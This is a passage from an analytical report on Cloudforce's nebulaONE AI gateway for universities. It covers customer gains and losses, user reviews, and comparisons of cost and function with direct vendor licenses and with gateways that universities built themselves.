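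Cloudforce can't easily escape this competition by moving to another cloud, because nebulaONE uses Microsoft's login system, hosted models and content filters. Cloudforce would have to replace or rework all of them to offer the software on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Until it does, a university that mainly uses one of those clouds needs a separate Azure account to use nebulaONE. Any increase in Azure's prices would also affect all of Cloudforce's customers, and Cloudforce could do little except cut its own fees.

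This dependence long predates M12's investment, so Cloudforce probably gave up little by taking the money. The investment could still make the dependence harder to end. A minority investor usually can't stop a company from working with a competitor, but its contract may give it other powers. Wang cites a survey in which about half of corporate fund managers required early notice of any takeover bid, and 12 percent required a right of first refusal, which lets the investor buy ahead of another bidder. If M12 has such a right, Google or Amazon might hesitate to spend months preparing an offer for Cloudforce that Microsoft could match.

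## Customers and competitors from February to December 2026

More universities adopted nebulaONE after the January round, but Cloudforce also lost a prominent customer. The University of Texas at Austin shut down UT Spark on July 1, 2026, and now gives its students and employees ChatGPT and Claude directly.

### New deployments

Ivey Business School in Ontario opened nebulaONE to its faculty and staff on February 4 and planned to add students on February 23. It was the first business school in Canada to do so, according to the school's *Ivey launches nebulaONE® to support the future of experiential business learning* (2026). Delia Campbell, the school's head of information technology, said Ivey chose the platform partly because it offers many models in one place, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A survey of faculty and staff found that many had experimented with AI but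 lacked confidence, training and clear guidance, so the school also planned workshops.

The University of Mary Washington in Virginia told its staff in January that nebulaONE would arrive during the spring, so that they could plan courses around it. According to the university's *MaryWash AI*, faculty, staff and students can use models from several developers without opening separate accounts. Each instructor decides whether students may use the platform in a course, so students with free access might not be allowed to use it in any of their classes.

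UNM is still testing the platform and does not expect to open it to the whole campus until 2027. The University of Surrey, by contrast, wanted students to have access as soon as possible, and its *My AI Surrey* tells them that the platform "is still in development."

None of the four has published usage figures.

### UT Austin's ten months with UT Spark

UT Austin installed nebulaONE in spring 2025 and began introducing it in stages to developers, researchers and faculty (UT Austin, *May 2025 CIO Updates*, 2025). It opened the platform to everyone that August as UT Spark (UT Austin, *UT Spark is Officially Here*, 2025). UT Spark therefore served the whole campus for about ten and a half months.

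In September 2026, UT Austin (2026) announced that everyone on campus could use Claude and ChatGPT Edu for free. The university called UT Spark "our first-generation AI platform" and the new services "more powerful and scalable." The announcement did not include UT Spark's user numbers or cost, or mention any problems with it.

One likely reason is that UT Spark had lost its main advantage over ChatGPT. When UT Spark opened, Cole Camplese, the university's vice president for technology, described it in The Daily Texan's *University launches official AI platform for students, faculty free of cost* (2025): "Essentially, what you see is ChatGPT." He said the difference was that UT Spark protected the university's data. ChatGPT Edu also has data protections, and UT Austin now offers a version with fewer features for people who work with health data covered by HIPAA. If students already wanted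 ChatGPT and the university could buy it safely, the university had little reason to offer a substitute.

Parts of UT Spark were also out of date. UT Austin listed GPT-5.1 and two Claude models for ordinary chat, but personal agents still ran on the much older GPT-4o. Price may have mattered too, since OpenAI was selling access to whole university systems for at most a few dollars per person a month. UT Austin has not published its terms with OpenAI or Anthropic.

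UT Austin stopped using the platform even though leaving took some work. According to the university's *Spark Retirement*, the platform did not export agents' instructions automatically, so people had to copy them by hand before the shutdown and rebuild their agents elsewhere. That might take ten minutes for a personal agent with a paragraph of instructions, but it would take longer for an official agent with a large file library and links to other agents.

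The University of California, San Francisco, a medical campus, made a similar change in February 2026, when it began replacing its own Versa Chat, which had about 9,000 users, with ChatGPT Enterprise. It kept the Versa API, which lets programmers use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through one secure connection, according to Marmon (2025), in *UCSF Launching OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in Early 2026*.

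### Nine reviews on G2

*nebulaONE AI Reviews* on G2, a website where people rate the business software they use, has nine reviews written between November 2025 and May 2026. The average rating is 4.8 out of 5. Six reviewers gave five stars, and none gave fewer than four.

The reviewers liked the fast setup. One had agents running in less than four weeks, and another had two in use within 30 business days. The second reviewer, Howard M., is evidently Howard Miller of UCLA Anderson, since he calls his platform AnderBRAIN. He reports more than 30 official agents after two years, which suggests that the school kept building after its first chatbots. Several reviewers also liked paying only for what they used. A head of digital services noted that many expensive licenses may go unused when people are just starting with AI.

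The complaints are more specific. Paul M., the director of IT at Cambridge Judge Business School, worried that rapid growth would dilute Cloudforce's service and raise support and maintenance charges, "which are already significant." Joop S., an IT adviser at another university, found the administrator tools limited and wanted a clearer view of what people were using and what it cost. This is a serious gap in a product that bills by consumption. Three months later, another reviewer listed "Analytics" among the dislikes. But Mark B. praised dashboards that show the number of users and which agents they choose, so administrators may disagree about how much detail they need.

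The head of digital services blamed Microsoft and his own university's approval process, rather than Cloudforce, for delays in getting new models. He said staff still brought their own AI tools or asked for others because nebulaONE could not easily reproduce every feature they had seen elsewhere. He expected staff to do this less as the product improved.

Nine reviews would be weak evidence even if every reviewer were candid. Cloudforce claimed more than 85 institutional customers in November 2025, so about nine in ten did not leave a review. Suppose 60 of the 85 were pleased and 25 were not, and pleased customers were four times as likely to write a review. About eight of every nine reviews would then come from pleased customers, although almost a third of customers were unhappy.

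The reviewers are also unusual users. Most are chief information officers or other senior IT staff, who may have chosen the platform and may have to defend its budget. None identifies as a student, and a student might care more about whether the answers are as good as ChatGPT's than about where the university stores them. Cambridge Judge sits on Cloudforce's customer advisory board, which gives it a say in future features. Advisory board members are probably more committed than the average customer, though Paul M. of Cambridge Judge gave the lowest score of the nine.

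One anonymous five-star review closely follows Cloudforce's product description on the same page. Both contrast nebulaONE with "traditional AI SaaS" (software sold by subscription) and praise "value-based consumption." The reviewer may have found the description accurate and borrowed its words, but the review adds little to what Cloudforce already tells buyers.

### Direct products from the model makers

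A university can avoid a gateway by buying directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. The vendor then runs the service, adds features and usually offers only its own models, although Microsoft's Copilot relies largely on OpenAI's.

OpenAI has been winning contracts for whole university systems. The University of Maine System signed a two-year agreement that gives ChatGPT Edu to every employee and matriculated student from July 1, 2026 (University of Maine System, 2026). The system is paying with investment income and is not charging campuses or students. A campus covered by such a deal has little reason to buy a general chatbot from Cloudforce.

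ChatGPT Edu also has higher reported usage than any gateway discussed here. Cedarville University reported in *Cedarville Magazine Summer 2026* (2026) that 82 percent of eligible people had activated their accounts and that 75 percent of those with active accounts used ChatGPT at least weekly. These figures suggest that about 61 percent of eligible people used it in a typical week. At Imperial College London, by contrast, Felix found that about 10 percent of those with access to dAIsy used it in a typical month.

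The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Cedarville is a much smaller university and may have promoted its service harder. It also slightly overstated its results by reporting that more than 60 percent of the campus used ChatGPT at least once a day, a figure that seems to include people who sent as little as one message every two days. Adoption was lower at Cal State, where only 47 percent of students and staff had activated their ChatGPT accounts after more than a year, but that is still well above the 27 percent of people at Imperial who had ever tried dAIsy.

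Anthropic sells Claude to universities in a similar way. According to UT Dallas' *Claude for Education FAQs*, the university runs Claude in an environment suitable for HIPAA data, and employees and students may use university data only through their university accounts. This weakens the argument that an institution with sensitive data must put its own software between its users and the model maker.

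Google and Microsoft can add AI to contracts that universities already have. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee offers Microsoft's basic Copilot Chat to everyone because its existing licenses cover the cost. It gives ChatGPT Edu to selected users and reserves its gateway for software development and research. Stronger versions can cost more; the University of Oxford, for example, charged £170 plus tax per person for a year of Gemini Pro.

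### Other gateway suppliers

Royal Cyber built PhoenixAI for the University of Chicago in the university's own Azure tenant, as Cloudforce does for its customers. The first version took six weeks to build. PhoenixAI offers OpenAI's models and lets administrators set limits for a group, course or department, according to Microsoft's *University of Chicago accelerates secure generative AI adoption with Royal Cyber* (2025). Microsoft promotes both Cloudforce and one of Cloudforce's competitors.

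Microsoft reports that PhoenixAI reached more than 35,000 users within six months, "with 25% active engagement." The university has about 35,000 students, faculty and staff, so "users" must mean people with access. A quarter of them would be about 8,750 people, but Microsoft does not say how often they used it.

It also reports a 95 percent saving compared with commercial products, based on an internal analysis that it does not describe. The saving depends heavily on the product chosen for comparison. At UC Davis' price of $12 a month, licenses for 35,000 people would cost $420,000 a month, and a 95 percent saving would reduce that to $21,000. That is only 64 percent less than the University of Colorado's bulk price of about $58,000 for the same number of people. At the University of California's price of about 18 cents, the licenses would cost roughly $6,000, which is less than the $21,000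 for PhoenixAI.

Portkey sells a gateway that mainly connects a university's software to models, while nebulaONE gives people a place to chat and build agents. Programmers connect to Portkey once and can then use models from several developers, while administrators set budgets, filter prompts and keep logs. A university can run the software itself or have Portkey host it. Internet2, a nonprofit consortium that runs a research network and negotiates cloud contracts for American universities, began offering Portkey in July 2025.

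Portkey may be easier for universities to buy than nebulaONE. Frank (2025) reports in *Internet2 Launches NET+ Portkey AI Gateway Service for Research and Education Community* that seven institutions tested Portkey's functions, reviewed its security and helped negotiate the terms, and that Internet2 supplies completed security and accessibility paperwork. A university that buys from Cloudforce may have to do more of this itself. But Portkey alone would not give lecturers a simple form for making an AI tutor.

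Smaller suppliers are also competing for whole campuses. The University of Law in Britain planned to introduce a Kalisa platform to 17,000 students and 3,000 staff, starting in September 2026.

### Gateways that universities build

Utah Valley University opened its own AI gateway to all employees on July 1, 2026, after a pilot with 360 people. It offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and open-source models that run on local computers. Users can compare models' answers, organize chats into projects and build agents, so it does much of what nebulaONE does. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that in the first week registered users rose 24 percent and active users rose 31 percent, but it does not give the totals.

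Each employee gets $5 worth of tokens a week, which would buy 500 exchanges with GPT-5.6 Terra at the one cent per exchange in the earlier example. If an employee used the full allowance every week, the university would pay $260 a year, compared with the $144 UC Davis pays for a ChatGPT Edu license. The university saves money only because most people will use much less than the allowance. Anyone who needs more can move to a paid option.

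Tyler Small, who directs Utah Valley's applied AI institute, said the technical team had built the gateway for "a fraction of the cost" of a comparable product, though he gave no price. The university is offering the design to Utah's other public colleges, which could save them much of the work. Small also warned that building a tool does not guarantee that people will use it. Utah Valley hired or assigned "AI Coaches" to help employees individually, an expense it would have even if it bought a gateway instead.

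Columbia University built its platform, CHAT, on LibreChat, a free open-source chat program. According to Columbia's *AICoP*, each user can spend up to 50 cents a day, or about $15 a month, unless a department sets a different limit. A user who doesn't log in costs nothing. LibreChat is a particular problem for Cloudforce because it gives a university a ready-made chat window, though the university still needs people to maintain it.

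The University of Birmingham in England built a gateway for programmers, who request access to a model. The university approves each request and limits how quickly they can use the model. *Build It and They Will… Build It?*, by the university's IT innovation team, reports that 99 percent of users want a chat window, but that researchers, lecturers and students have increasingly asked to connect models to their own software. The gateway does not store conversations, so each program has to keep its own.

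The University of Birmingham is also testing nebulaONE. It says its IT team chose the platform so that people who cannot write code could build agents that work together and draw on separate university databases. This is encouraging for Cloudforce because Birmingham had the skills to build a gateway and still wanted outside software for another group of users. However, the university has not reported any results from the pilot.

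The main options divide the work and the cost roughly as follows:

| Option | Who runs it | Models | Who pays if use rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu | OpenAI | OpenAI's | The university, for credits beyond those in the license |
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Depends on the contract |
| Gemini Pro at Oxford | Google | Google's | Google, within the license's limits |
| Copilot Chat | Microsoft | Mainly OpenAI's | Microsoft, within the basic service |
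| nebulaONE | The university, with Cloudforce | Several developers' | The university |
| PhoenixAI | University of Chicago, with Royal Cyber | OpenAI's | The university |
| Portkey | The university or Portkey | Several developers' | The university |
| Utah Valley's gateway | The university | Several developers' and local models | The university up to $5 a week per employee, then whoever buys the paid option |
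| Birmingham's gateway | The university | Several developers', through Azure | The university, within its rate limits |

Since OpenAI introduced credits, a university that buys ChatGPT Edu can end up with both unused licenses and large bills from its heaviest users.

### Maryland's eight services

In December 2026, the University of Maryland listed TerpAI in its AI catalog beside seven other services: ChatGPT Edu, Claude Enterprise, Gemini with NotebookLM, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the search tool Perplexity, Adobe's image generator Firefly, and UMD Virtual Agent, a chatbot the university built.

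Many of these tools do similar things. A student who wants help with a difficult reading could use TerpAI, Gemini or Copilot. If the lecturer has set up UMD Virtual Agent, it can answer from course materials, quiz the student and transcribe lecture videos. A TerpAI agent could answer from the same readings, but the university promotes UMD Virtual Agent, its own chatbot, for this because it works inside the course website.

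The services differ more in who can use them. ChatGPT Edu and Claude need paid licenses, and Perplexity is open only to faculty and staff in a pilot. TerpAI seems to be the free general service for people who do not need anything more specialized. The university calls it its "premier generative AI offering" and manages it more closely than any other commercial AI service in the catalog. But a researcher with Level 3 data has to use ChatGPT Edu or Claude instead.

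A university with a gateway may therefore still have to buy licenses, which changes the cost comparison. If the campus in the earlier example kept 500 ChatGPT Edu licenses at Maryland's Standard price of $30 a month, they would add $15,000 to the platform's $21,000 monthly bill at low use, for a total of $36,000. Access for all 20,000 people at Colorado's bulk price would cost less, about $33,300.

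Other campuses combine services in a similar way. George Mason University's *AI Toolkit* recommends Copilot for everyday work, PatriotAI for questions and tasks specific to the university, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for research and custom software. That gives nebulaONE a useful but much narrower role than "AI for the whole campus." When CU Boulder introduced ChatGPT Edu, it told users that the service would not replace existing tools. Vanderbilt University likewise added ChatGPT Edu in January 2026 while updating its own platform, Amplify, according to the university's *Vanderbilt expands multi-tool AI strategy with ChatGPT Edu, Amplify 2.0 and more* (2026).

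### Whether model makers will absorb the gateway

One argument for gateways is that models change quickly. On February 11, 2026, Columbia University added GPT-5.2 and two smaller models to CHAT and removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and another older model, according to its *Release Notes*. A ChatGPT subscriber would also have received new OpenAI models, probably sooner. A gateway is more useful when the best model for a task comes from a company other than OpenAI, because the university can add that model without moving everyone to a new product and can keep the same spending limits and records.

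Universities can be slow to add new models. Columbia added Claude Sonnet 4.5 in May 2026, about seven months after Anthropic released it, and only for some users. The University of Cincinnati added Claude to its platform, BearcatsGPT, in July. The university limited Claude to public data, banned its use for federally funded research and excluded Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (*Claude now available in BearcatsGPT AI platform*, 2026). A person with a direct Claude license approved for sensitive data could do much more with it. The delays probably come more from contracts and security reviews than from software.

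Agents give universities a better reason to stay with nebulaONE. UCLA Anderson would have to rebuild more than 30 agents if it left, including some that connect to its course software. A university that has set up database permissions would have to redo those too. Model makers have their own agent builders, but each company has an interest in keeping customers on its own models. A gateway can let a university change an agent's model and keep its instructions, though staff would still need to test the new model because it might follow those instructions differently.

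The ordinary chat window is the part of Cloudforce's product that model makers can most easily replace. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell campus accounts with data protections, and UT Austin bought both, so its users can choose between two developers without a gateway. Those users also get new features directly from the developers, while Cloudforce has to reproduce features such as document editing or coding agents. Its customers have already noticed that some are missing.

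A model maker is less likely to help customers divide their work among its competitors. UCSF kept its API to divide work this way, and Birmingham built one. Both APIs serve programmers, while most nebulaONE users chat or build agents without code. Cloudforce could sell more of the connections and controls that universities keep behind the chat window, but it would then compete with Portkey, Microsoft's own tools and the universities' programmers.
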